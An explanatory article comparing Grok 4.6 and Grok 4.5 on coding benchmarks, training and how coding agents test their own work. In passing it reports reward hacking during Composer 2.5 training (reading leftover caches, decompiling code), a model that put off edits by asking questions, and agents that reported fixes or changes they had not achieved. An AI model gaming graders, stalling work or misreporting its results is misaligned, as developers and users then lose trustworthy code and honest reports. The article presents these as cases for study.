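# Grok 4.6 compared with Grok 4.5 at coding and at testing its own work

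## What SpaceXAI released and what it claimed

Grok 4.6 is a large language model that the American company SpaceXAI released on 12 August 2026, five weeks after its predecessor, Grok 4.5. Both models can answer questions and write documents, but SpaceXAI built them largely for programming. A user asks for a fix or a new feature, and the model works through the software project and returns changed code. SpaceXAI said that Grok 4.6 codes better than Grok 4.5 and published a table of test scores. It also said, in one sentence and without figures, that the new model had begun to check its own work more on long tasks.

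The second claim matters because people increasingly leave such models to work alone for hours. If nobody catches a mistake in the first hour, the model builds all its later work on it.

### The company and its coding partner

SpaceXAI is the former xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded. It combined with SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). It took its new name in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Its legal name is still XAI LLC, according to a footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), and many press reports still use "xAI".

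Cursor is a popular code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and the San Francisco startup that makes it, Anysphere, is commonly called Cursor too. In April 2026 SpaceX announced an agreement under which it could either buy the startup for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026). The technology site tbreak reported that SpaceX took up the option to buy on 16 June. The broadcaster WTOP (2026), citing the regulatory filing, reported that Cursor would become a wholly owned subsidiary once the deal closed in the third quarter. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026), citing a later filing, reported that the purchase took effect on 14 August.

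Cursor was still a separate company when both models came out, though it had already signed a takeover agreement. The deal closed two days after Grok 4.6's release. Some reports dated the acquisition too early. In July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Grok 4.5 as SpaceXAI's first release since acquiring Cursor, and SiliconANGLE put the purchase in June. Although separate, Cursor was not a neutral party. Both models received extra training on anonymized records of how Cursor's customers work, and Cursor ran one of the coding tests that SpaceXAI published.

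### Where people could use the two models

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), the model was available that day in Cursor on every plan, through an API that lets other companies' software use the model, and in Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding tool, which runs in a terminal (a text window for typing commands). It was not yet available in the European Union, where access was expected in mid-July.

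SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 in the same three places on 12 August, at the same basic price, and through resellers such as OpenRouter, Vercel and Cloudflare. It also became the default model in SpaceXAI's add-ins for Microsoft Word, PowerPoint and Excel. Amazon's cloud service added it on 18 August, according to AWS's *Grok 4.6*. Cursor kept offering Grok 4.5 as well, so its customers could try both models on the same job. Neither launch included the consumer Grok apps or the social network X, but SpaceXAI planned to add the models there later.

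### From a bug report to a graded patch

A small bug fix can explain the technical terms in SpaceXAI's claims. The Grok 4.5 announcement includes a sample request to find and fix the bug in a one-line JavaScript function that should return the median of a list, which is the middle value once the list is in order. The function sorts the list and then returns the item at position "length divided by two". For a list of three items, that is position 1.5, which doesn't exist, so the function returns nothing useful.

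Suppose this function is part of a larger project and a user asks Grok to repair it. The model itself only takes in text and images and produces text, so a program called the **harness** carries out its actions. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools, such as opening a file, changing a file or running a command. When the model writes a tool call, the harness runs it and returns the result, which the model uses to generate its next step. A model working in this loop is a **coding agent**. Cursor and Grok Build each supply a harness, as do the organizations that run coding tests.

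The agent opens the file, spots the impossible position and rounds it down. It could report success immediately, or it could first run the repaired function on the list 3, 1, 2 and get the correct answer, 2. Running the function is **self-testing**, but this test misses two bugs. JavaScript sorts numbers as text by default, which puts 10 before 9, so the function still returns 10 for the list 10, 9, 1, when the median is 9. It also handles lists of even length incorrectly. For 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3, when the median is 2.5. An agent that tries these two lists will find that it has more to fix.

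A **trajectory** is the full record of such a run, from the request through every tool call and result to the final message. The median repair might take five or six steps. A **long-running task** takes many more, often over hours.

A setting called **reasoning effort** partly determines how much the model thinks before each step. AWS lists low, medium, high and extra high for Grok 4.6. Grok 4.5 only went up to high. SpaceXAI's main table compares the two Grok models fairly, with both at high, but shows rival models at their own top setting, "max".

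The agent returns a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. On a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a common scoring method, a grader then checks the patch, usually by running tests. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes one such benchmark, DeepSWE, in which the agent has to read the codebase, edit files, run commands and produce a patch that passes checks of behavior and correctness. Graders often use **hidden tests**, which the agent cannot see and so cannot tailor its code to. If the hidden tests for the median function include the list 10, 9, 1, the agent that only rounded down fails, no matter how confident it sounded in its closing message. In InferenceEval, which SpaceXAI built from changes to its own production software, a patch that fails a hidden check of the whole system loses all its points from the hidden tests of the individual parts.

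**Pass@1** is the share of tasks that an agent solves on its first attempt. An agent that solves 66 of 100 tasks, with one try at each, has a pass@1 of 66%.

A pass@1 score depends only on the finished patch. An agent that writes a correct median function straight away gets the same score as one that first writes a faulty version, tests it, then finds and fixes the sorting error. Pass@1 could therefore rise whether self-testing increased, decreased or stayed the same, so SpaceXAI's second claim needs separate evidence.

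### What SpaceXAI wrote, and what others made of it

The table in SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) compares Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on ten benchmarks. Grok 4.6 scores higher than Grok 4.5 on all ten. On the five coding benchmarks, the gain ranges from 2.8 to 11.9 percentage points, but Grok 4.6 does not rank first among the four models on any of them.

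SpaceXAI makes the self-testing claim earlier on the same page, in a passage about turning ideas into working projects. The passage gives its staff's impressions from trying the model on projects meant to challenge it. "On longer trajectories, we also started to see more self-testing and verification," SpaceXAI wrote, adding that the model checks its work before it moves on.

This is a modest statement. "Started to see" describes what the staff noticed, and it could apply to a habit that appears in most long runs or only in some. SpaceXAI did not define a "longer" trajectory. "More" presumably means more than Grok 4.5, but SpaceXAI gave no baseline in that sentence and made the comparison with Grok 4.5 in the next one, which is about visual and interactive projects. The claim is also about the amount of checking, not its quality. An agent that tested its median function ten times on the same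 input, 3, 1, 2, would be doing more self-testing but would still deliver code with the bug.

Cursor also published an article on its own site, *Introducing Grok 4.6*, which contains the same sentence word for word. Its forum post, *Grok 4.6 is now Live!*, goes further and presents the staff's observation as a feature of the product, stating that on longer trajectories "it does more self-testing and verification".

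Press reports varied in the same way. The Free Press Journal stayed close to the original, writing that the company said it had observed more of this behavior. SiliconANGLE wrote that the model is "more likely to check its work for errors" on long projects, which sounds like a measured frequency. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) referred to "enhanced" self-testing, which suggests that the checks are better as well as more frequent. None of these reports added its own observations, so they are not separate support for the claim.

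### The model cards

SpaceXAI also published a model card for each model, which is longer and more useful than the announcement. A model card describes how the developer trained a model, how the model scored in tests and what safeguards it has. The Grok 4.6 card is about forty pages long. It covers the five coding benchmarks from the announcement and a sixth, SWE-Marathon, whose tasks can take an agent several hours. For each benchmark, SpaceXAI states the harness, the reasoning effort and, in nearly every case, an outside organization that ran the test.

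The Grok 4.6 card has no measurement of self-testing, even though its introduction presents longer autonomous work as one of the model's main advances. The Grok 4.5 card included a related internal SpaceXAI test, FalseClaimBench, which checks whether an agent reports edits, fixes or commands that it never carried out. The Grok 4.6 card has no result for this test, so readers can't use the cards to compare the two models on it.

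The Grok 4.6 card is dated 12 August, the day of the release, and SpaceXAI revised it on 17 August. According to the changelog, the revision corrected results on a cybersecurity test, a self-harm test, a test of honesty under pressure and a legal benchmark. It also added results for mechanical part design and web search, and moved an internal test of GPU programming to harder tasks. The changelog lists no corrections to the six coding benchmarks.

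The first version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the model's release, and a revision followed on 20 July. Grok 4.5's coding scores are the same in both versions, but some of its rivals' scores changed. On APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software integration and fault diagnosis, the score listed for Claude Fable 5 fell from 65.5% to 54.8%.

By 13 August, Forkast had reported that Grok 4.6 was the second release in a row to ship without a model card. Forkast had made the same complaint about Grok 4.5 at launch, in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026), and it was fair then because the card did not appear until the following week. For Grok 4.6, the complaint conflicts with the date on the card. That date does not prove that the file was online that day, and SpaceXAI's announcement does not link to the card, so a reporter could easily have missed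 it. Either way, the gap was at most a few days, and the card is now available.

Forkast made a narrower objection, which has held up better. It pointed out that SpaceXAI cited more self-testing on long trajectories without giving detailed data on how the model fails. The card includes many results on safeguards, but none on how often Grok 4.6 checks its work or how often those checks miss a fault.

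### Later models

Grok 4.6 was SpaceXAI's newest model for less than six weeks. Grok 4.7 replaced it on 21 September 2026, with a new base model and longer, harder reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). Grok 4.8 was still unreleased on 6 December. A teaser image had started rumors of a launch on 9 December, but Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, found no official date or benchmark results.

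## How training changed between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

SpaceXAI appears to have built both models on the same underlying network. For Grok 4.6, it changed the training that followed by running supplemental training for longer, preparing a new set of examples for the model to imitate, and rewarding the model for good results on a wide range of practice tasks. It published no experiment that tests these changes separately, so nobody outside the company knows how much each one contributed to the coding scores or the extra self-testing.

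Cursor has published much more about how it trains its own coding models, the Composer series. Because Cursor developed both Grok models with SpaceXAI, its Composer reports are a good guide to methods that SpaceXAI mentions only briefly, though Grok's training may differ in the details.

### What the two models share

SpaceXAI places Grok 4.6 in a "1.5T-scale model family" that began with Grok 4.5. The figure presumably means about 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Both models have a pretraining cutoff of January 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text and code. The models match in size and cutoff and were released five weeks apart, which suggests that SpaceXAI built both from the same pretrained network. Neither model card confirms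 this, but it fits Cursor's later statement that Grok 4.7 has a new, larger base model.

SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the launch statement quoted in Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026). The company removed duplicates from the data, scored it for quality and selected material by field.

Grok 4.5 is a **mixture-of-experts** model, according to Cursor. In an ordinary network, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts network splits some of its layers into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. This lets the network store a lot of knowledge without using all of it at every step. Kimi K2.5, the mixture-of-experts model that Cursor used as the base for Composer 2, has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them,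 about 3%, on any one token, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). SpaceXAI gives no such figures for Grok in either card's account of training.

Both Grok models were also trained on Cursor's records. For Grok 4.5, Cursor said these records amounted to trillions of tokens and included existing software and exchanges between developers and coding agents. The exchanges can include failed commands, error messages and what the developer or agent tried next, whereas a public repository usually shows code after someone has fixed it. This material could plausibly teach a model how people check and repair code, although Cursor did not measure that effect. The Grok 4.5 data also accidentally included a snapshot of Cursor's own code.

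The published recipes compare as follows.

| Stage | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Cutoff of January 2026 | Cutoff of January 2026 |
| Supplemental training | "Targeted midtraining" and anonymized Cursor records | Longer run with model-generated data, engineering data, anonymized Cursor records and an improved optimizer |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Source of examples not stated | Examples from Grok 4.5, screened by models |
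| Reinforcement learning | Difficult problems in software engineering and knowledge work | Knowledge work, general coding, kernel optimization, web development, computer-aided design and more |

### A longer supplemental training run

Supplemental training continues the next-token prediction of pretraining on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI used model-generated data on reasoning and advanced technical concepts, along with high-quality engineering data. Some of the data is from as late as June 2026. SpaceXAI did not say which model produced the generated data, how much of it there was, or how much longer the run lasted.

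It also improved the optimizer, the procedure that uses the model's prediction errors to adjust its parameters. A better optimizer can get more learning out of the same data and computing time. SpaceXAI did not name the one it used. For this stage of Composer 2, Cursor used AdamW, a long-standing choice that sets the size of each parameter's change separately. It used Muon for Composer 2.5, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Muon adjusts a whole table of parameters together and evens out the change so that a few strong patterns don't dominate it. SpaceXAI may have made a similar switch, but that is a guess.

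SpaceXAI called the outcome "a stronger foundation" for the later stages but gave no measurements. An experiment by Cursor makes the claim plausible. Cursor gave three copies of Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model about one-fiftieth the size of Grok, different amounts of extra training on code. It then put all three through the same short fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards in reinforcement learning. The experiment compared only three copies of one small model, but it does test whether a stronger foundation improves the results of later training.

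Microsoft AI (2026) reported that the early stages of training its model MAI-Thinking-1 supply knowledge and predictive skill but don't determine how the model behaves or handles long tasks. A longer supplemental run could therefore make Grok 4.6 better at writing a test or understanding a failed one, but whether it runs a test at all may depend more on the later stages.

### Examples written by Grok 4.5

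In **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, a developer trains a model to imitate chosen trajectories. The model learns to predict the agent's next step from everything that came before it in the trajectory.

For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI used Grok 4.5 to regenerate these trajectories. Grok 4.5 worked through tasks in science and mathematics, software engineering and office work, at different levels of reasoning effort and in different harnesses. SpaceXAI probably varied the harnesses because they differ in the tools they offer and in how they report results, so a model trained on only one may do worse in another. Other models then screened out "problematic traces". SpaceXAI said that the model fine-tuned on the remaining examples showed strong performance and improved behavior, but again gave no figures.

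*SWE-Master* (2026) describes one way such a pipeline can work. Two existing models served as teachers by attempting to fix real software issues. They explored the project, changed files, wrote and ran unit tests (small tests of individual parts of a program), and revised their changes when a test failed. The researchers collected 3 to 12 attempts at each issue. A student model trained to imitate such records can learn to test code as well as write it.

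The usual next step is to keep only the attempts that solved the task, because a model trained on failed attempts learns to imitate their mistakes, according to *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026). *SWE-World* (2026) describes a two-part filter. Simple rules first remove attempts that misuse tools, run out of time or never submit an answer. A trained model then judges whether each remaining attempt solved the issue, so the software doesn't have to be run. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) also removed attempts in which the agent changed files belonging to the grading tests. Its filters cut more than a million attempts to 600,000.

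SpaceXAI did not define "problematic", which matters for self-testing because a filter that removes every trajectory containing an error would also remove those in which the agent found and fixed the error. *VeriGraph* (2026), a project on data-analysis agents, kept a small share of trajectories with failed steps to teach self-correction, provided that the agent recovered and reached an acceptable answer. A similar filter at SpaceXAI would have kept useful examples of checking, but one that favored short, clean runs could have removed many of them.

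Filtering Grok 4.5's trajectories for success also leaves no examples of tasks it failed on every attempt. *FailForge* (2026) addresses this by turning repeated failures into extra training material. SpaceXAI mentions no such step, so the hardest tasks may have been scarce in Grok 4.6's training examples.

### What a model-based filter can miss

A filter can also pass on faults that it doesn't detect. Suppose Grok 4.5 tries to repair the JavaScript median function, which sorts 10 before 9, but tests it only on the list 3, 1, 2, which doesn't expose the bug, and reports success. If the model that screens the trajectory also misses the sorting bug, it will accept the run, and Grok 4.6 will train on an example of a weak test followed by a confident report. Grok 4.6 could learn to test more often and still miss the same kind of bug.

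*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found evidence of this problem by having models judge their own solutions and those of other models. Judges tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves and from models in their own family. Even when the solver came from another family, a judge was more likely to accept its wrong answers if the two models were more similar. Strong reasoning models gained the least from judging their own work and the most from a judge from another family.

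A shared family is only part of the difficulty, because some errors are hard for any model to spot. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-by-step checking in advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own answers, but GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors harder to spot than its own. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make errors that are harder to detect, and that using a larger judge sometimes doesn't help when assessing a strong model. These studies used models from 2025, so the exact error rates may have changed since.

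*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that choosing among candidate answers by agreement between models from different families gave better results than using a single model as the judge. It did so on all seven benchmarks, and again when the researchers changed the model that produced the answers. Those benchmarks mostly have short answers. Agreement is harder to judge for coding trajectories, since two correct patches may look nothing alike.

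For code review, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) defines a blind spot as a defect that one model misses and another catches. It measures the overlap between two reviewers as the number of defects both found divided by the number found by at least one. If one model finds defects A, B and C, and another finds B, C and D, the overlap is two out of four, or 50%. A low overlap means the second reviewer adds a lot. Developers can also run the code, which gives evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, and have people inspect a sample of the trajectories that passed.

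SpaceXAI did not say whether it took any of these precautions or which models did the screening. The risk of shared blind spots would be greatest if it used Grok 4.5. Cursor could have supplied judges from another model family. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes smaller models derived from Composer 2.5 that judge and score work during training. Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi, so such a judge would have a different base from Grok, although Cursor helped train both Composer 2.5 and Grok.

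### Practice on tasks with checkable results

In **reinforcement learning (RL)**, the model learns by attempting tasks. The developer supplies a task, an environment in which the agent can act, and a way to score the result. Cursor described the basic cycle for Composer 2. The model attempts the same task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters according to how each score compares with the group's average. If four out of eight attempts pass and a pass earns 1 point, the average is 0.5. Each pass is 0.5 above average and each failure is 0.5 below, so the procedure makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely in future and the steps in the failing attempts less likely.

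If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Useful tasks therefore have to be near the limit of the model's ability. Cursor said many of the problems for Grok 4.5 had to be hard enough that even the leading models would fail them.

SpaceXAI said it trained Grok 4.6 on office work, general coding and specially built environments for kernel optimization, web development and computer-aided design. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A grader can compare a kernel's output with a reference and then time it, and an agent can do the same before it submits its work. An agent can also check websites and mechanical parts, for example by testing whether a page loads or whether a part has the right dimensions. SpaceXAI did not say which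 of these environments were new since Grok 4.5 or how much it trained the model in each.

For Grok 4.5, Cursor's engineers specified a problem and how to verify a solution. Large groups of AI agents, using the company's previous model, then built, tested and refined the training environment. According to Cursor, some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build by hand.

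Cursor has described one method in more detail for Composer 2.5. An agent receives a working program with many tests and deletes one feature, leaving the rest working. The model in training must then rebuild the feature, and the tests for that feature determine its reward. AI Engineer gives the example of a function that adds up a shopping cart. The tests check that it returns zero for an empty cart and 2,800 cents for two items at 1,250 cents each and one at 300. A function that ignores quantities returns 1,550 and fails. The model can write the function in any way that passes, because the grader checks what the code does and doesn't compare it with the deleted original.

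A faulty training environment can reward the wrong behavior. During the training of Composer 2.5, the model sometimes recovered deleted information from leftover files. In one case it found an old cache and worked out its format to read a missing function's signature, which lists the function's inputs. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. This is **reward hacking**, getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring agents. If nobody had caught them, the reward would have encouraged the model to search for leftover files instead of writing and checking code.

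### Why a reward for the result can teach checking

A model can learn to test its work even if the developer doesn't reward testing directly. Suppose an agent's first attempt at a certain kind of task succeeds 50 times out of 100. If the agent checks its work before finishing, finds 30 of the 50 failures, and repairs 15 of them, it succeeds 65 times instead.

The general formula is p + (1 − p) × d × r, where p is the success rate of first attempts, d is the share of failures that checking detects, and r is the share of detected failures that the agent repairs. With the numbers above, this gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.65.

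If half of the attempts in training include such checks, the average success rate is 57.5%. Attempts with checks succeed 7.5 percentage points more often than this average, and attempts without them succeed 7.5 points less often. Over many tasks, training makes checking more common, although the grader scores only the final result. A filter that keeps only successful trajectories has a similar effect during SFT. If half of Grok 4.5's trajectories contained these checks, a perfect filter would raise their share to about 57%.

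This explanation of how Grok 4.6 could have come to test itself more is an inference, and SpaceXAI has not shown that it is correct. Alternatively, the new SFT examples may have contained more testing, or the graders may have rewarded testing directly. Verification was already an aim in training Grok 4.5. Cursor had said that the environments for Grok 4.5 taught that model to "recover from mistakes, and verify results".

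A direct observation from another model supports the mechanism. Cursor, which later helped train Grok, reported in its article *Composer* that the first Composer model learned "on its own" to write and run unit tests during RL. Cursor did not report how often the model did so before and after RL.

Checking helps less on tasks where first attempts usually succeed. If they succeed 90% of the time, the same quality of checking raises success only to 93%. Checking can also do harm when a bad test leads the agent to break correct code. In the first example, if the agent wrongly doubts 10% of its 50 correct solutions and breaks half of those, it loses 2.5 successes per 100 attempts and ends at 62.5%. The reward for checking also depends on what the grader covers. If the hidden tests for the median function never include a list like 10, 9, 1, an agent earns no extra reward in training by checking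 for the sorting bug.

Long tasks weaken the learning signal because it is hard to tell from a final score which of hundreds of actions helped. A useful test may get the same credit as a pointless search. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback where the model had gone wrong. It inserted a short hint at that point, observed how the hint changed the model's likely next step, and trained the model to be more likely to take that step without the hint. Cursor used this method for tool errors, coding style and communication. Neither company has said whether Grok 4.6 received such feedback about testing.

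Penalizing effort also affects how much checking a model learns to do. Composer 2 lost some reward for using more tokens, tool calls and turns, but the penalty grew more slowly as a run got longer. Cursor calculated it as ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)), where x is the total effort and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen here only for illustration, a check that adds 5 units of effort raises the penalty by 2 points when x is 3 and by about 0.5 when x is 99. A penalty of this kind would encourage more testing on long tasks than on short ones, the pattern SpaceXAI's staff described. SpaceXAI has not said whether it used one for Grok 4.6.

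RL can also teach a model unwanted ways to avoid failure. Cursor found that a version of Composer had learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because the grader did not penalize it for code it never wrote. The company noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. RL can also lead a model to test its work too much. Cognition, which makes the Windsurf code editor, reported in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that its model learned to work through more turns on hard problems as RL continued. Staff who used the model also saw overthinking and "excessive self-verification", and the company was still looking for the right balance.

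## How a coding agent tests its own work

A coding agent tests its work the same way it does everything else, by having the harness run a command and reading the result. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary coding session ends when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information, so an agent can stop right after its first edit without testing anything.

### One turn of the loop

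Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's terminal coding tool, divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. If a user asks the agent to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again.

For the median function, the agent plans its repair and rounds the position down. It then needs a check, which consists of an input and an expected result. Suppose it picks the list 10, 9, 1 and expects 9. The harness runs the function and returns 10. The agent must work out whether the function or the expectation is wrong, since either could cause the mismatch. Here the function is wrong, so the agent changes the sort to compare numbers. It then reruns this check and the earlier ones, in case the repair broke something, and moves on to lists of even length.

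A command can fail because a test found a fault or because the test never started, so the output needs to be read carefully. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent's attempt to repair Django, a Python web framework. The agent's edit used a name that the code had not imported. The program that runs Django's tests relied on the edited code, so it crashed before reaching either of the two requested tests, but the agent still reported a fix.

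Agents also often print a value instead of checking it against an expected result. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found more print statements than automatic checks in the test files of all five models it compared. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and 5 automatic checks on the issues it solved. Printing helps an agent explore unfamiliar code, but it exposes a fault only if the model notices that the value is wrong.

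### What each kind of check can catch

A project's existing tests are good at catching changes that break working features. Developers wrote them before the change, so they don't depend on how the agent interpreted the request. *TDAD* (2026) cites a study of 33,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) by agents, in which failed automated checks and newly broken features were among the most common reasons for rejection.

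Existing tests are much less likely to catch bugs in new behavior. If none of the median function's tests use numbers above 9, they may all pass despite the sorting bug. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects, has this problem because it grades patches with the projects' own tests. An agent can pass 5.3% of the benchmark's tasks without fixing the issue, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025).

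Tests the agent writes can cover the new behavior, including cases no developer has tried. But the same model chose the input, the expected result and the code, so one mistake can affect all three.

Without running the program, a type checker looks for values of the wrong kind, such as text where the code needs a number. A build turns the source code into a program that can run. These checks catch misspelled names, missing files and calls with the wrong inputs, but they don't show whether a result is correct. The median function with the sorting bug would pass a type check, because it takes a list of numbers and returns a number. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to add a dropdown menu to a web page. It changed one form, the build succeeded, and it reported that all the changes were in place,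 but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries were still text boxes.

Running the program and looking at it can expose faults like that one. An engineer at Anthropic asked a single agent to build a retro game maker with a level editor and a playable test mode. The application looked fine at first, but in play mode the characters didn't respond to the controls. A second setup, with a separate evaluator agent that clicked through the running application in a browser, produced a playable game. That setup also had a planning agent and cost more than 20 times as much, so the evaluator was not the only difference. Even after several rounds of tuning, the evaluator missed bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly.

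The quickest check is for the agent to reread its change. Rereading can catch leftover debugging code or an edit in the wrong file, but it gives the agent no new evidence about how the program behaves. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and can make it worse. In one comparison it cites, GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and then fixed 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7% of its errors, presumably because its few errors were harder to spot.

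### Why long tasks need more checking

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making an error that will spoil the result unless a check catches it. Without checks, the chance of completing 200 steps with no such error is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the agent uses checks to find and fix 70% of the errors, the risk per step falls to 0.3%, and the chance of finishing with no errors left rises to 55%. If it fixes 90%, that chance rises to 82%.

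The general formula is (1 − e(1 − c))^n, where e is the chance of an error at each step, c is the share of errors that checks repair, and n is the number of steps. It gives these chances of a clean run when e is 1%:

| Steps | No checks | 70% of errors repaired | 90% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| 200 | 13% | 55% | 82% |
| 2,000 | Almost 0% | 0.2% | 14% |

An agent that never checks its work usually finishes a 20-step task without an error, but at 2,000 steps most runs end with an error even with very good checking.

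The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk, that errors are independent, that the agent makes each repair before building on the error, and that checks never damage correct code. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which changes the result. If half the tasks carry a risk of 0.5% per step and the other half 1.5%, the average is still 1%, but 21% of unchecked 200-step runs contain no errors.

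Independence is the least realistic assumption. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents, one of them built on Grok 4.7, on 73 software features, each developed over 2 to 10 stages. Agents received one request at a time and built on their own earlier code. Hidden tests graded every stage, but the agents never learned the results. Agents passed the next stage's tests of new behavior 70.2% of the time after passing a stage, compared with 22.6% after failing one. Some features are harder than others, but the gap was still wide among agents on the same stage of the same feature (72.6% against 29.0%).

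The 13% figure can still hold despite this, because it depends only on the risk of failure staying steady until a run's first failure. FeatureArc roughly fits that condition. Among runs with no failure so far, the pass rate at later stages ranged from 66.6% to 77.7% and showed no downward trend. The calculation understates how badly the other 87% of runs can go, since one error tends to lead to more. Of the 525 FeatureArc runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with a feature that worked as a whole.

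The figures for runs with checks are less certain, because an error the agent has repaired can stay in the trajectory, where the model may read it again. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls it self-conditioning when past errors lead to later ones, and estimates that something similar occurred in roughly 20% to 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks. If repaired errors also make later errors more likely, the true figures are below 55% and 82%.

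Agents in FeatureArc had more trouble finding old errors than fixing them. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and fixed it in 34 of those. The agent had already missed these errors once when checking its work, so they were probably harder to find than a typical new mistake.

### What a passed self-test is worth

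Bayes' rule gives the chance that a patch is right once it has passed a test. Suppose 60 out of 100 patches are right, and 57 of those (95%) pass the agent's own tests. If half of the 40 wrong patches (20) also pass, then 57 of the 77 passing patches are right, or 74%. If only a fifth of the wrong patches (8) pass, that share rises to 57 out of 65, or 88%.

The chance that a passing patch is right is bs / (bs + (1 − b)f), where b is the share of patches that are right, s is how often right patches pass, and f is how often wrong patches pass. When f equals s, a pass adds no information and the chance stays at b, which is 60% here. Lowering f can improve the chance much more than raising s. With f at one half, raising s from 95% to 100% would only increase the chance from 74% to 75%.

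Agents usually keep editing until their tests pass, but the example tests each patch only once. Suppose each wrong patch that fails gets one more edit, which leaves it wrong but gives it another 50% chance of passing. Then 30 of the 40 wrong patches eventually pass, and the chance that a passing patch is right falls from 74% to about 66%.

For real agents, a passing self-test can be much weaker evidence that the code is correct. In FeatureArc, 73.8% of stages ended on a passing self-test, and 52.7% of those passed the hidden tests of new behavior, only about two percentage points more than the 50.4% rate for all stages. These figures imply that about 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests ended on a passing self-test, compared with about 70% of those that failed.

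A passing self-test barely predicted success even when the previous stage had passed, so errors left over from earlier stages don't explain why the self-tests were so uninformative. Among stages that followed a passed stage, 71.3% of those with a passing self-test succeeded, compared with 70.2% overall. Among stages that followed a failed stage, the figures were 24.5% and 22.6%. A failing self-test was not much more informative, since 45.2% of the stages that ended on one still passed the hidden tests.

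### Tests that share the code's mistake

If an agent wrongly takes the median of an even-length list to be the upper of the two middle values, it will write a function that returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, and a test that expects 3. The test will pass because it contains the same mistake as the function.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 runs in which an agent finished engineering simulation code that then failed an independent benchmark. In 71 of them (28.5%), the code and the agent's reference calculations contained the same unchecked assumption or error. The sample includes only failures, so it doesn't show how often self-testing works.

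A test is more likely to miss a fault if the model reads the faulty code before writing the test, because the test may then check for what the code does instead of what it should do. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites research in which tests generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, down from 25%.

Trying more inputs doesn't help if they all rest on the same assumption. *VerifierBench* (2026), which had agents write programs to grade solutions to coding tasks, calls this "confirmatory self-testing". One agent's grader wrongly restricted which files a solution could change, and the agent tested it only with a solution that changed a permitted file.

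An agent's own tests can miss a failure even when the instructions clearly state the requirement. Wang and colleagues looked at 60 FeatureArc stages in which the agent's tests covered every listed requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, the instructions explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed to meet.

### Tests too weak to fail

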